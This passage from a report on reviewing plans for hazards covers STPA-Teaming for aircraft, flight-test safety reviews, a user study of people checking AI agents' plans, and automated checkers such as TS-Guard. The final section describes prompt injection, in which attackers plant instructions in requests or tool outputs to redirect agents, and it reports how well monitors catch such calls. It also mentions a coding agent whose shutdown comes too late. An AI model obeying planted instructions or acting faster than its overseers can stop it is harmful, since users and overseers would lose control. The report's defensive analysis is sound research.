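Farag and colleagues came closest to an answer in results published in October 2026. They had nine models write complete plans and then revise them for safety. On average, 67% of the unsafe runs had hazards only during the task, 19% only afterwards and 14% both. The hazards afterwards are mainly things the robot left on or open, so roughly a third of the unsafe runs probably included an omission of this kind. The hazards during the task are a mixture of omissions and other errors. Serving food on a dirty plate, for instance,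 could mean that the robot chose the wrong plate or failed to wash the right one.

Gemini 3 Pro, the best planner in the study, had a different pattern. Of its unsafe runs, 62% were unsafe because of hazards that remained afterwards. When the same model judged single actions, it recognised 99.2% of the unsafe ones but also rejected 22.7% of the safe ones. A reviewer with that skill would catch nearly every dangerous step in a plan, but most of this planner's faults were probably steps that it had left out.

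## Aircraft teams: steps that are safe alone and unsafe together

A plan can contain every necessary step, each safe on its own, and still be dangerous because two of the steps are unsafe together. For example, if two aircraft are on a collision course at the same height, either can avoid the other by climbing. If both climb at the same rate, they remain on a collision course, even though each pilot's command would have worked alone.

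Andrew Kopeikin, an engineer then at MIT, worked with Nancy Leveson and with Natasha Neogi of NASA to extend STPA to such cases. Analysts use the extension, STPA-Teaming, to look for *unsafe combinations*, which are sets of control actions that lead to a hazard together even though each may be safe alone.

### Why teams need more than one controller's table

A pilot gives an autopilot a goal, watches it fly the aircraft and intervenes if necessary. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) contrasts this fairly simple relationship with human teams, whose members agree on roles, hand tasks to each other and keep track of what the others know. Engineers want to build similar teamwork into drone swarms and mixed groups of crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

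Kopeikin and his co-authors describe nine features of such teamwork. Controllers may coordinate directly, supply each other with feedback or commands, and keep their process models consistent. They may share authority over the same command or transfer it. Four things may change during a mission: who may give which commands, who commands whom, who belongs to the team, and who can communicate with whom.

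Kopeikin and colleagues looked for these features in 101 interactions from the aerospace literature and found more complex teamwork in the systems that were not yet in service. Their sample included drone light shows, formation flights and ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system in which the units on two aircraft coordinate their responses. They caution that the sample doesn't represent all systems.

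Ordinary STPA can already handle some of these interactions. In one example, software proposes a course of action for a fleet of drones and a human operator approves it. The approval is unsafe if it comes so late that the proposal no longer serves the mission. This could happen because the software keeps revising its proposal, so the operator never finishes reviewing it. The unsafe control action describes only the operator's command, and the software's behaviour is added later as a possible cause. When two controllers each give a reasonable command and only the combination is dangerous, it isn't obvious whose table should contain the fault.

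### Four problems of authority

In his 2024 doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority, which here means the right to give a particular command.

Suppose a crewed helicopter and a drone are watching a wildfire in a narrow valley where firefighters are working. Each aircraft can track the edge of the fire, and each can fly low to see through the smoke. There are two hazards:

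- H-1: no aircraft is tracking the fire while people are working near it.
- H-2: the two aircraft come too close to each other.

The four problems could then look like this:

| Problem | In plain terms | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Nobody gives a command that the situation requires | The helicopter's crew and the drone's operator each assume that the other aircraft is tracking the fire (H-1) |
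| Overlap | Several controllers give a command that only one of them should give | Both aircraft fly low in the same smoke (H-2) |
| Transfer | Control passes from one controller to another at the wrong time or incompletely | The helicopter leaves to refuel before the drone has started tracking (H-1) |
| Mismatch | The controllers' powers or commands don't fit together | The helicopter's crew orders the drone to climb, but the drone accepts orders only from its operator (H-2) |

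The first two rows show why a reviewer can't judge whether a step is safe by checking only one aircraft's plan. "Fly low" is harmless as long as the other aircraft stays high, and a helicopter that doesn't track the fire causes no hazard if the drone tracks it.

### From the control structure to sixteen combinations

STPA-Teaming changes the last three of STPA's four stages. Analysts include the nine features of teamwork when they draw the control structure. Each controller's process model covers its collaborators as well as the process it controls, so the diagram for the valley would show what the drone's operator believes about the helicopter.

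In the third stage, the analysts list combinations of commands. For two controllers that can each give two commands, Kopeikin and colleagues start with a table of every way the team can give or withhold them. There are four yes-or-no choices, so the table has 2⁴ = 16 rows. In general, there are 2ⁿᵐ combinations for *n* controllers with *m* commands each.

The sixteen combinations for the valley fit into a square. The helicopter's choices are on the left and the drone's are along the top, and a dash means that neither hazard results:

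| | Drone: neither | Drone: flies low | Drone: tracks | Drone: tracks and flies low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helicopter: neither** | H-1 | H-1 | – | – |
| **Helicopter: flies low** | H-1 | H-1, H-2 | – | H-2 |
| **Helicopter: tracks** | – | – | – | – |
| **Helicopter: tracks and flies low** | – | H-2 | – | H-2 |

Seven of the sixteen combinations are hazardous. One of them, written in the style of an unsafe control action, is "The helicopter tracks the fire and flies low, and the drone flies low and does not track, when smoke hides the aircraft from each other [H-2]."

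As in ordinary STPA, the entry needs a context. In clear air the crews might see each other in time, and H-1 can't arise if nobody is working near the fire. Even these two conditions, each true or false, give four contexts in a table like the one for train doors. The analyst has to judge all 16 combinations in each context, which makes 16 × 4 = 64 cases.

Timing and duration need a second table. Every lasting command has a start and an end, and each row shows which event comes first. In one row, for example, controller 1 starts command A before controller 2 ends command B. Kopeikin and colleagues show eight rows for their small team, because the two commands can be divided between the controllers in two ways and each controller's event can be a start or an end (2 × 2 × 2 = 8).

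These rows always put controller 1's event first. If the two controllers aren't interchangeable, the analyst also needs the eight rows in which controller 2 acts first. Handing over a single command, such as tracking, needs more rows of the same kind, because both controllers' events then concern the same command. The dangerous row is "the helicopter ends tracking before the drone starts tracking".

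Two plans can each pass a check on duration and still leave a gap in tracking when combined. If the helicopter is due to track until 14:00 and the drone is due to start at 14:05, each command lasts long enough by its own plan's standard, so the five-minute gap shows up only when the plans are checked together.

### Abstraction

The table grows quickly. Four aircraft with two commands each have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and five have 1,024, without counting differences in context or timing. Kopeikin uses an algorithm based on *abstraction* to manage this growth and automate part of the work. The algorithm leaves out details at first, so that one row can represent many.

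In the valley, an analyst could begin by ignoring which aircraft does what and asking only two questions. Is at least one aircraft tracking the fire? Are two or more flying low? The answers give four combinations:

| At least one tracks? | Two or more fly low? | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | None |
| Yes | Yes | H-2 |
| No | No | H-1 |
| No | Yes | H-1, H-2 |

The table has four rows whether there are five aircraft or fifty. The analyst fills in aircraft names only for the three hazardous rows, and may not need to even there, because a designer can already identify the missing rule from "Nobody tracks the fire."

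The saving depends on the aircraft being alike in the respects that matter. Suppose only the helicopter has a radio that can reach the firefighters. If the drone alone tracks the fire, nobody can warn them, so the first row now contains a hazard. The analyst has to split the row by which aircraft is tracking. As with the "doesn't matter" entries in the train tables, one row can hide a dangerous case among harmless ones, and someone has to know about the radio to notice it.

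### Explaining a combination

The fourth stage asks how an unsafe combination could come about. Kopeikin and colleagues divide this into four steps, which an analyst could apply to the two aircraft flying low as follows:

1. Consider how the controllers might come to act this way. For example, each may have decided separately that it needed a better view.
2. Look for causes within each controller. The drone's software may have an outdated position for the helicopter.
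3. Look for causes in the teamwork. The crews may have agreed that one aircraft at a time would fly low without agreeing which would go first.
4. Look for other causes, such as a failed radio link or wind that pushes an aircraft down. This step is much the same as in ordinary STPA.

In the third step, analysts can go through the nine features of teamwork again, using each one to raise questions. For example, if the team's membership can change, what does the drone do when a third aircraft arrives that nobody told it about?

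Analysts can then trace each explanation to a design decision, such as letting both aircraft fly low without permission. A designer can reverse that decision and give the helicopter's crew authority over low flight, whereas someone reviewing a plan can only change its steps.

### The case study

Kopeikin tried STPA-Teaming on a system in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work as a team, and identified causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had not found.

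This supports the claim that analysts find more when the procedure makes them ask about teamwork. But a causal factor is part of an explanation from the fourth stage, and a new one can explain an unsafe command that the earlier analysts had already listed. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that the search for combinations found commands they had missed. A second analysis may also find more because someone has looked at the system again. The comparison would have been more convincing if separate teams had used the two methods at the same time, as they did at the fertiliser plant. It is also weaker because the person who applied the new method had invented it.

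Brittany Bishop, another of Leveson's students, has since used the method in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024) to analyse an early concept for laser links between aircraft. The beam needs a clear line of sight and precise pointing, so both aircraft have to cooperate to keep the link. Bishop found that failed parts, mistakes within one controller and poor coordination between several could each break the link. This shows that the method can be used on another system at an early stage, but her analysis comes from the same research group and doesn't measure how much the search for combinations adds.

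### Ten steps, 45 pairs and 1,024 subsets

The same arithmetic applies to a plan, even if a single agent carries it out. A plan with *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of steps and 2ⁿ subsets, counting the empty one and the whole plan:

| Plan | Steps | Pairs | Subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-step plan | 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| The chorizo plan | 12 | 66 | 4,096 |
| A household task of the length used in CAPSafe | 22 | 231 | 4,194,304 |

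A reviewer who judges each of ten steps on its own has considered 10 of the 1,023 possible combinations of one or more steps, or about 1%. Checking every pair as well brings this to 55, or about 5%, but would still miss a hazard that arises only when three steps are combined.

These percentages don't measure how many hazards the reviewer misses. Nearly all the subsets are probably harmless, and many of the dangerous ones are dangerous for the same reason. If steps 3 and 8 are unsafe together, 2⁸ = 256 of the 1,024 subsets contain both, but the reviewer needs to find that pair only once.

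If the executor carries out the plan exactly as written, the only subset that occurs is all ten steps. The other subsets still matter because the executor can skip a step, or a step can fail, which leaves a different combination from the one the reviewer approved. They also matter when the whole plan is dangerous, because someone has to work out which steps are responsible before repairing it.

### Private data read in one step and published in another

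Suppose a software agent is asked to fix a fault in a public program. Step 3 of its ten-step plan reads a file in the company's private records to find the cause. Step 8 posts an explanation on a public page. The agent has permission to do both. Reading the file discloses nothing to outsiders, and posting explanations is part of the job. But if the explanation contains details from the file, the two steps together publish private data.

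The calendar agent's listing of events and its email about the medical appointment were also safe alone and unsafe together. This plan is longer, so the reviewer also has to remember at step 8 what the agent read at step 3.

A third step can change whether a pair is safe. Steps 3 and 8 are unsafe together, but if step 6 removes the private details, all three are safe together. A reviewer who looks only at pairs would object to this sound plan. A reviewer who approves it because of step 6 is relying on that step to work, and if it fails, steps 3 and 8 are unsafe again.

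The case is closer to Kopeikin's aircraft when two agents share the work. One agent reads the private file and writes its findings into shared notes. The other turns the notes into a public post. Neither plan contains both steps, and each agent may leave it to the other to remove the private details, which is a gap in authority. If each agent has five steps, the ten steps still form 45 pairs, but only 20 of them lie within a single plan. A reviewer who checks each plan separately can't find a fault in the other 25.

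### Previous actions as part of the context

A defender of ordinary STPA can reply that none of this requires a new kind of unsafe control action, because the context, as Leveson and Thomas use the term, can include previous actions. An analyst can then write the fault in the agent's plan as "The agent provides the Post command when the text draws on a private file that it read earlier [H-1]." This statement has all five parts of the Handbook's pattern and belongs in the "given" column.

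This works for every unsafe combination of steps in a sequence, because each combination has a last step whose context can include the earlier ones. If two commands start at the same moment, as when both aircraft climb, each can be part of the other's context: "The pilot provides the Climb command while the other aircraft is climbing." Unsafe combinations are therefore not a counterexample to the claim that the four categories are complete.

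The rewriting leaves the amount of work unchanged, though. Pairing each of the ten steps with every earlier step still gives 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 pairs. For larger combinations, step 10 alone has 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of earlier steps, and the total over all ten steps is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023. These are the same non-empty subsets of steps as before, now listed as contexts instead of commands.

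Reviewers can use the categories to describe the hazard once someone has found it, but the categories don't identify which earlier steps to consider. The screening form has a prompt for each of the four types and a blank space for the context. Kopeikin's tables provide more help because they list the combinations, but the analyst still has to decide which are hazardous and in what circumstances.

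A reviewer can shorten the search by starting from the hazard, as in the kitchen example. Publishing private data requires a step that reads something private and a later step that sends something out. If a ten-step plan has two steps that read private data and three that send something out, the reviewer has to check at most six pairs instead of 45.

The reviewer can also replace the history with a condition that summarises it, such as "the agent's working text contains private data". This condition becomes true at step 3 and stays true until something removes the data, so each later step needs only one additional check. Information flow control automates this with labels. Kopeikin's abstraction similarly saves work by letting the analyst drop details that don't affect the hazard.

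Such a condition covers only the kind of combination that whoever chose it had in mind. Suppose a hospital's agent publishes patients' ages in one report and their home villages in another, both without names. If each report is acceptable alone, neither is labeled "private", but a reader who combines them may be able to identify the only 94-year-old in a small village. To catch this, the reviewer would have to ask what the reports reveal together, which a check for private sources doesn't prompt them to do.

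Previous actions may also lie outside the plan. The agent could have read the private file during yesterday's task and kept it in its notes, so today's plan would include the posting step but no reading step. All 45 pairs would then be harmless. Outsiders may find it especially hard to learn about such actions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three systems-safety methods to an AI coding agent used inside a frontier AI laboratory. It takes each method as far as the available information allows and specifies what the laboratory would have to disclose for the analysis to continue. For the posting agent, a reviewer would need at least a record of what it had read before the plan began and still had in its notes.

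## Flight tests and everyday assistants: people as reviewers of plans

Flight testers write down each manoeuvre in advance, and people from outside the test team check the plan for hazards before the aircraft takes off. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, Montes (2016) compared this usual review with an STPA analysis of the same test. Montes was an Air Force major with a degree in flight test engineering, and Leveson supervised the thesis.

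### The usual review

At Edwards Air Force Base, the engineers and aircrew who plan a test also write its safety plan. They fill in a worksheet for each *test hazard*, a danger that comes from the test or the new equipment rather than from ordinary flying. The worksheet lists the hazard's causes, the accident it could lead to, procedures that make it less likely, and corrective actions in case it happens. A board of senior engineers and operators then reviews the worksheets. The estimated risk determines which level of management must approve the plan.

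The board has no diagram of the system, and its members change depending on who is available. Montes concludes that the review covers only what the planners and that day's board members happen to think of. Thomas made the same criticism of analysts who think up contexts without a list.

The review also tends to start late. The technical plan is usually already going through approval while the planners are still drafting the safety plan. By then, adding a warning or extra training is easier than rearranging the test.

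Montes also used the titles and descriptions of several hundred archived worksheets to sort them by STPA's definitions. Only 40% named a hazard in STPA's sense. Of the rest, about half named an accident and half named a specific unsafe control action or its cause. So the testers had been finding unsafe control actions for years without using the term, but they had no systematic way to find the ones they had missed.

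### A wingman that flies itself

For the comparison, Montes chose a project by students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School. A pilot flew the lead aircraft, and software flew a second one, the wingman, in formation with it. The wingman could fly about a nautical mile to the lead aircraft's side, several thousand feet behind it, or somewhere in between. The lead pilot could order a change of position by pressing a button to send a message or by rocking the aircraft's wings.

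Two pilots also sat in the wingman. The evaluator pilot set up each manoeuvre and switched the automation on. The safety pilot could take over at any moment by touching the flight controls.

The students' safety plan had a single worksheet, for a mid-air collision. It gave three causes: an error by the crew, an error in the software, and losing sight of the other aircraft. Montes drafted a second plan for the same test, with four hazards:

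- H-1: an aircraft gets too close to another flying object.
- H-2: an aircraft is heading for the ground and will hit it unless someone corrects its path.
- H-3: an aircraft loses aerodynamic stability.
- H-4: an aircraft leaves the test area.

He drew a control structure that included air traffic control, the test control room, both aircraft, and the pilots and software in each. He then examined the control actions and found 392 unsafe ones. He used these to derive 46 procedures for before and during the flight, eight corrective actions for when a hazard occurs, and seven actions for after an accident.

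His format goes through the test one manoeuvre at a time and lists the expected result and applicable unsafe control actions for each. It also covers the transitions between manoeuvres. This is close to screening a plan step by step, with manoeuvres as the steps.

### What the STPA plan added

The total of 46 procedures exaggerates the difference between the plans. The students had 13 numbered procedures and also paragraphs on training and other safeguards, which Montes split into separate items. Several procedures have almost the same wording in both plans. Montes writes that he finished his own safety measures before reading the students' and that he used the same older plans as they did, which may explain the overlap. But some of his footnotes describe items as split off from the students' version, so he may also have revised his plan after reading theirs.

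His footnotes single out twelve procedures, which are a better guide to what he added:

- Four concern the airspace. For example, the leader must keep the formation more than five nautical miles from any boundary.
- Three deal with peculiarities of the equipment.
- Four turn passing remarks or unstated practices into requirements, such as mounting the radio pods that link the aircraft on the same side of both.
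- One separates out a check that the collision-avoidance software is on standby, and requires it before every manoeuvre.

The three about equipment are the most interesting. The leader's display doesn't show whether the wingman has received a push-button order, so the leader must check with the wingman's crew. The wingman's panel for setting the height difference between the aircraft needs an extra digit, and the confirmation screen may look much the same without it, so the evaluator pilot reads the setting aloud. The software can't follow the leader through a turn towards the wingman when the two are side by side, so the leader must not turn sharply that way.

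Under the four categories, the wrong height setting is a command with the wrong amount, and the turn towards the wingman is a command given in a dangerous context. The lost order belongs among the loss scenarios, because the leader gave the right command and it had no effect. Montes left the list of 392 out of the thesis because it was sensitive, so nobody outside the project can trace which question led to which procedure.

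The four questions probably don't explain all of these results. Montes learned about the display and the panel by studying the design and talking to testers, and a reviewer with only the written plan could have done neither. The airspace procedures depend on H-4 being on the hazard list. The students' only worksheet was about collisions, and someone who asked all four questions about that hazard could still have let the wingman leave the test area.

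Montes's definition of a hazard also changed which emergency actions the plan could include. On the students' worksheet, the hazard was the collision itself, and the only corrective action was to carry out the appropriate emergency procedures. Montes's hazard, H-1, begins earlier, when the aircraft get too close but the pilots can still act to avoid a collision. For instance, if the wingman leaves its assigned height, the safety pilot switches the automation off and flies clear. Part of this gain is relabelling, though, because the students had a similar rule for losing sight of the other aircraft and listed it under prevention.

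### Sixty hours instead of ten

The students spent about ten hours on their safety plan. Montes spent about 60 hours on his: five on the control structure, 40 on the unsafe control actions and 15 on writing. He estimates that a team that knew the system and had better tools would need about 40 hours in total, still four times as long as the usual method takes.

Forty hours for 392 unsafe control actions is about six minutes each. At that pace, the 28 hazardous entries in the chorizo table would take nearly three hours. The review would probably take less time than that, since a kitchen is simpler than a formation flight, but few people would spend even one hour reviewing a dinner plan.

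The extra time makes the comparison hard to interpret. If the students had spent another 50 hours on their worksheets, they might have found the problem with the height panel too. Montes was also trying out a format he had designed himself. But he knew the system less well than the students, who had used simulators and talked to the designers, and this should have put his plan at a disadvantage.

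A thorough analysis can also be hard to read. Montes added references in the text from each procedure to the unsafe control actions behind it, and testers told him this made the document difficult to follow. He recommends keeping the references in separate tables. A board would then read the 46 procedures and consult the 392 entries only when it doubted a procedure.

Many of the procedures leave the final judgement to the crew. For example, the wingman's pilots confirm the software's mode, the intended manoeuvre and the height setting by question and answer before each manoeuvre. This confirmation is the same kind of condition as capturing the cargo craft only once it reports free drift.

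### Six plans and 248 reviewers

People who use an AI assistant to pay a bill have no board of senior engineers to review its plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well such users review the plans themselves. The 248 participants, recruited online, each worked through six everyday tasks with an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The bank, airline and other services were simulated.

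The plans for three of the tasks were faulty and the other three were correct. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit each plan before it ran, another could approve or change each action as the plan ran, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. Participants received a five-pence bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

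Everyone also answered whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table gives the answers of the two groups that couldn't edit plans, followed by the percentage of correct results in all four groups:

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct: no involvement | Correct: approving actions | Correct: editing the plan | Correct: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 80–89% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
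| Pay a credit card debt | Faulty | 79–89% | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Faulty | 90–97% | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94–97% | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 84–87% | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

These two groups trusted 87% of the faulty plans and 87% of the correct ones, averaged over the three tasks of each kind. Across all participants, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was only 0.06.

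He and colleagues measured this with *calibrated trust*. Participants scored 1 if they trusted a plan of the highest quality or distrusted any other plan, and 0 otherwise. The average was about 0.5 in every group, whether or not participants could edit the plans. Someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would also score 0.5.

The measure is harsh in one respect, because it counts trust as misplaced whenever a plan has any fault. The credit card plan had a fault but still produced the right result in 78% of the fully automatic runs, so trusting it was not unreasonable. Trust in the currency plan was more clearly misplaced. That plan never worked unless someone changed it, yet at least 80% of the people who couldn't change it trusted it.

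The researchers suggest that the plans misled people because they were well organised and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

Reviewers like these barely reduce the share of faulty plans. Suppose that 10 of 100 plans are faulty and a reviewer accepts 87% of both the correct and the faulty ones. About 78 correct plans and 9 faulty ones get through, so a tenth of the accepted plans are faulty, the same share as before the review. The reviewer has also rejected about 12 correct plans and only 1 faulty one.

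### Two transactions in one step

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and also sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent carried out only one action per step, so one transaction never happened.

The group that approved each action failed this task every time. They had no reason to reject a correct transaction when the agent proposed it, and the software did not let them add the missing transaction once the plan was running. Reviewers of household robots' plans had the same problem with omitted steps.

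Participants who could edit the plan had a button for splitting a step in two, and a tutorial had explained the rule of one action per step. Even so, only 10% to 13% of them ended up with both transactions.

Editing also damaged the three plans that had been correct, lowering their average scores from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on the researchers' five-point scale. It helped significantly in the currency task but did significant harm in the alarm task. With the editing buttons, participants most often deleted steps (394 times, compared with 183 additions and 126 splits), and some complained that the plans were too detailed. A step may well be superfluous, but before deleting it, it is worth asking whether leaving it out is dangerous, which is the first of the four questions.

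### Faults that appear only when the plan runs

The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the result was nearly always wrong. The agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Choosing an itinerary is a harmless step, like "Email Bob the new time", and the error was in which itinerary the agent chose. People who approved each action could catch this error, and they raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. Most of them still accepted a wrong itinerary or got the trip wrong for some other reason.

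The problem also occurred in other tasks. Of 717 runs with a plan of the highest quality, 235, about a third, still ended in a wrong result. In 48.9% of these failures, the agent chose the right action but got details wrong, such as a value. In another 48.5%, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. It chose the wrong action in only 2.6%. In STPA's terms, most failures were commands with wrong content or missing commands, and nobody could have found them by reading the plan.

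Newer models would make fewer of these mistakes, so the success rates are a poor guide to assistants in 2026. The results on trust may remain more relevant. If an assistant's plans are nearly always right, its users have less reason to read them closely, and the remaining faults could be even harder to notice.

People who could edit plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who approved actions reported more effort. Both groups were less confident than people who left the work to the agent. The study covered only six tasks in one sitting, so it can't show how carefully people review plans after many requests. Experience may not help much, since participants who knew automatic assistants well were slightly worse at judging whether a finished task had the right result.

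### What the four questions might have changed

The participants had no screening form. A form like the one in the first section would probably have helped in the currency task, because each copy has room for only one command, so a reviewer would have had to separate the two transactions to fill it in. For the trip, participants could have attached a condition such as "choose only an itinerary that includes Nara on 4 October".

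In the flight task, the user mentions an important meeting next Wednesday and then asks for flights out and back tomorrow. Unless tomorrow is that Wednesday, the agent books flights for the wrong day. A reviewer who filled in the expected context might have noticed this. The researchers counted the plan as correct because it followed the request, so a participant who distrusted it for this reason would have scored 0.

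These are guesses about what a form would do. At Edwards, a trained analyst with 60 hours and access to the testers used the categories on a plan that people had written, which suggests that the categories can help an expert find things that a quicker review misses. In the user study, untrained people spent a few minutes on each AI-generated plan without using the categories, and they overlooked even simple faults. Neither case shows whether an ordinary user with the form would do better.

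The form could also do harm, because asking for objections to every step might lead participants to make more unnecessary changes. They already spoiled correct plans without any encouragement to look for problems. A direct test would give the form to half of the participants and count the faulty plans each group repaired and the correct plans each group damaged. It would also have to record how long each group took, since the comparison at Edwards shows how easily a more careful method can do better just by taking longer.

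### Approval as a control action

A reviewer who approves a step is also a controller, because the approval is a command that lets the executor go ahead. The four questions therefore apply to the approval too.

The following example is the author's own and builds on the credit card task. An agent wants to pay 12,000 dollars from the user's savings towards a credit card debt and asks for permission. There are two hazards:

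- H-1: money goes to the wrong account or in the wrong amount.
- H-2: a bill is still unpaid after its due date.

| User's command | Withheld | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve this payment | The user misses the request and the bill stays unpaid (H-2) | The amount or the account is wrong (H-1) | Before the agent has looked up the debt (H-1); after the due date (H-2) | N/A |
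| Allow all payments to this card | The agent waits for permission while the user is travelling (H-2) | The agent can't recognise a duplicate bill (H-1) | Before the user has checked that the agent has the right card (H-1) | It ends before the next bill is due (H-2); it continues after the user has closed the card account (H-1) |
| Stop this payment | A wrong payment goes through (H-1) | The payment was correct, and the bill stays unpaid (H-2) | After the bank has sent the money (H-1) | N/A |

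Doing nothing until the user approves prevents only H-1, just as withholding a dose from the painkiller pump prevents only an overdose. Many designers would nevertheless treat it as the safe default.

The second row matters because of buttons such as "don't ask again". A single approval is a discrete command, but these buttons grant a permission that lasts, so the fourth category applies. A user who clicks one to avoid another interruption may never think about when the permission should end.

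Approvers also depend on feedback. If the request reads only "Pay the credit card bill?", the user can't notice a wrong amount. Similarly, the wingman's crew had a confirmation screen on which a missing digit was hard to see. Requiring one pilot to read the number aloud to the other was an easy way to make them look at it.

### When a correct command comes too late

The last row of the table includes a command that is wrong only in its timing. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* gives a similar example from an AI company that uses a coding agent internally. The company's security staff order the agent to be shut down only after it has produced harmful output. They may have recognised the danger in time but been delayed by the company's decision procedure, or the warning may have reached them late. The analysis relies on public documents about AI companies, so it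 shows how delays in monitoring and intervention can make valid commands ineffective, but not how often this happens.

A reviewer can check for this fault before the plan runs. A stop command works only if

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm),

where the terms on the left are the times people need to notice the problem, decide what to do and make the command take effect. The term on the right is the time between the first sign of trouble and the point at which the harm can no longer be prevented.

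The wingman test improved both sides of this inequality. The safety pilot only had to touch the controls, which kept the time to act short. The software also had to fly at least 200 feet below the leader in formation and 500 feet below when rejoining it, so a mistake would take longer to cause a collision. For the credit card payment, the bank could hold the transfer for an hour and let the user cancel it.

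Some steps leave no such margin. The calendar agent can't recall its email to Bob, so the user has to see the text before the agent sends it.

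## Automated step checkers: language models as reviewers

A person can't read every email and payment a busy agent proposes, so some developers have a second language model review them. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces TS-Guard, a checker of this kind, and TS-Bench, a benchmark for testing such checkers.

The agents in the study work in a loop. The agent writes a short thought and a tool call, software runs the call, and the agent reads the result before it proposes the next one. The checker judges each call just before it runs:

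yₜ = f(aₜ, Hₜ, u, T)

Here aₜ is the proposed call, Hₜ is the history of earlier calls and their results, u is the user's request and T is the set of tool descriptions. The verdict yₜ is 0 (safe), 0.5 (controversial) or 1 (unsafe).

Unlike a reviewer of a written plan, TS-Guard has the results of the earlier steps, so if the calendar has rejected a change, the rejection is in the history. However, its input does not include the steps still to come.

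### Labels that depend on the request and the tool

The test set has 7,188 proposed calls from three existing collections. AgentHarm contains malicious and harmless user requests. In Agent Security Bench (ASB) and AgentDojo, the user's request is harmless, but an attacker has planted instructions in the request or in a tool's output, a technique called *prompt injection*. Mou and colleagues labelled the calls by rule:

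| Collection | Safe | Controversial | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Every call for a harmless request | Any other call for a malicious request | A call for a malicious request to a tool that experts marked as harmful |
| ASB | Calls to normal tools | Calls to the attacker's milder tools | Calls to the attacker's aggressive tools |
| AgentDojo | Calls that serve the user's task | – | Calls that serve the attacker's task and change something |

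In one example from AgentHarm, a user asks for a picture of two politicians shaking hands, then a video based on it, and then a post that presents the video as real. The call that makes the video is controversial, and the call that posts it is unsafe. Both calls would have been safe if the request had been harmless. The steps look innocent separately, but the request connects them, so a checker can object to the video before the agent posts it.

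These rules save a lot of work, but they don't count accidents as unsafe. If the request is harmless and nobody is attacking, every call counts as safe, whatever it does. The calendar agent's email about the medical appointment would be labelled safe, and so would a call that moved the wrong meeting. If a checker flagged either one, that would count as a false alarm. STPA analysts spend most of their time on unintended faults like these.

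### Training with three questions

TS-Guard is a retrained version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It writes a brief analysis, then assesses whether the user's request is malicious, whether an attack caused the call, and how harmful the call is.

The training set has 2,193 calls, from a fourth collection called AgentAlign and from parts of ASB that aren't in the test set. For each call, the model writes 16 answers, and each answer earns a reward:

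r = 1 − (e₁ + e₂ + e₃)/3

Each e is 1 if the model got that question wrong and 0 if it got it right. An answer with the right harm rating but the wrong answer about the attack gets two thirds of the reward. Training then makes answers that scored above their group's average more likely. Mou and colleagues found that rewarding all three questions led to fewer false alarms than rewarding the harm rating alone.

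### Accuracy and false alarms

In the results below, controversial calls count as unsafe. This report's author calculated the false-alarm figures from the accuracy, detection rates and label counts that Mou and colleagues give.

| Collection | TS-Guard: unsafe calls caught | TS-Guard: safe calls flagged | GPT-4o: unsafe calls caught | GPT-4o: safe calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 97% | 46% | 96% | 78% |
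| ASB | 94% | 4% | 60% | 29% |
| AgentDojo | 89% | 7% | 100% | 62% |

GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, caught every unsafe call in AgentDojo but also flagged most of the safe ones. TS-Guard did much better on AgentDojo and ASB, but on AgentHarm it still flagged nearly half of the calls that served harmless requests.

Flagging even 7% of safe calls can make most warnings false when unsafe calls are rare. In AgentDojo, 29% of the calls are unsafe. Suppose that in ordinary use only 10 calls in 1,000 are unsafe. At its AgentDojo rates, TS-Guard would catch about 9 of them and also flag about 73 safe calls, so only about one warning in nine would be justified.

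A developer could reduce the false alarms by stopping only the calls that TS-Guard rates as fully unsafe. On AgentDojo, this would bring the false alarm rate below 1%, but the share of unsafe calls caught would fall from 89% to 53%. TS-Guard gave the middle rating to more than a third of the unsafe calls, although AgentDojo has no controversial calls.

### Effects on the agent's work

LlamaFirewall ends the agent's run when its checker flags an action. Mou and colleagues' own system, TS-Flow, passes the checker's analysis to the agent and lets it choose another action. They tested both systems on AgentDojo, with TS-Guard as the checker and GPT-4o as the agent. The attacker's task succeeded in 56% of cases without a checker and in about 1% with either system. The agent completed 27% of the users' tasks without a checker, 21% with LlamaFirewall, and 43% with TS-Flow.

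One reason for the increase is that an unguarded agent wastes steps on the attacker's task. Completion stayed at about 43% for an agent running on Qwen2.5-14B, which was misled by far fewer of these attacks even without a guard.

The explanation in the feedback also helped. With the Qwen agent on ASB, attacks hidden in tool outputs succeeded 7% of the time when the agent received TS-Guard's full analysis and 26% when it received only the harm rating.

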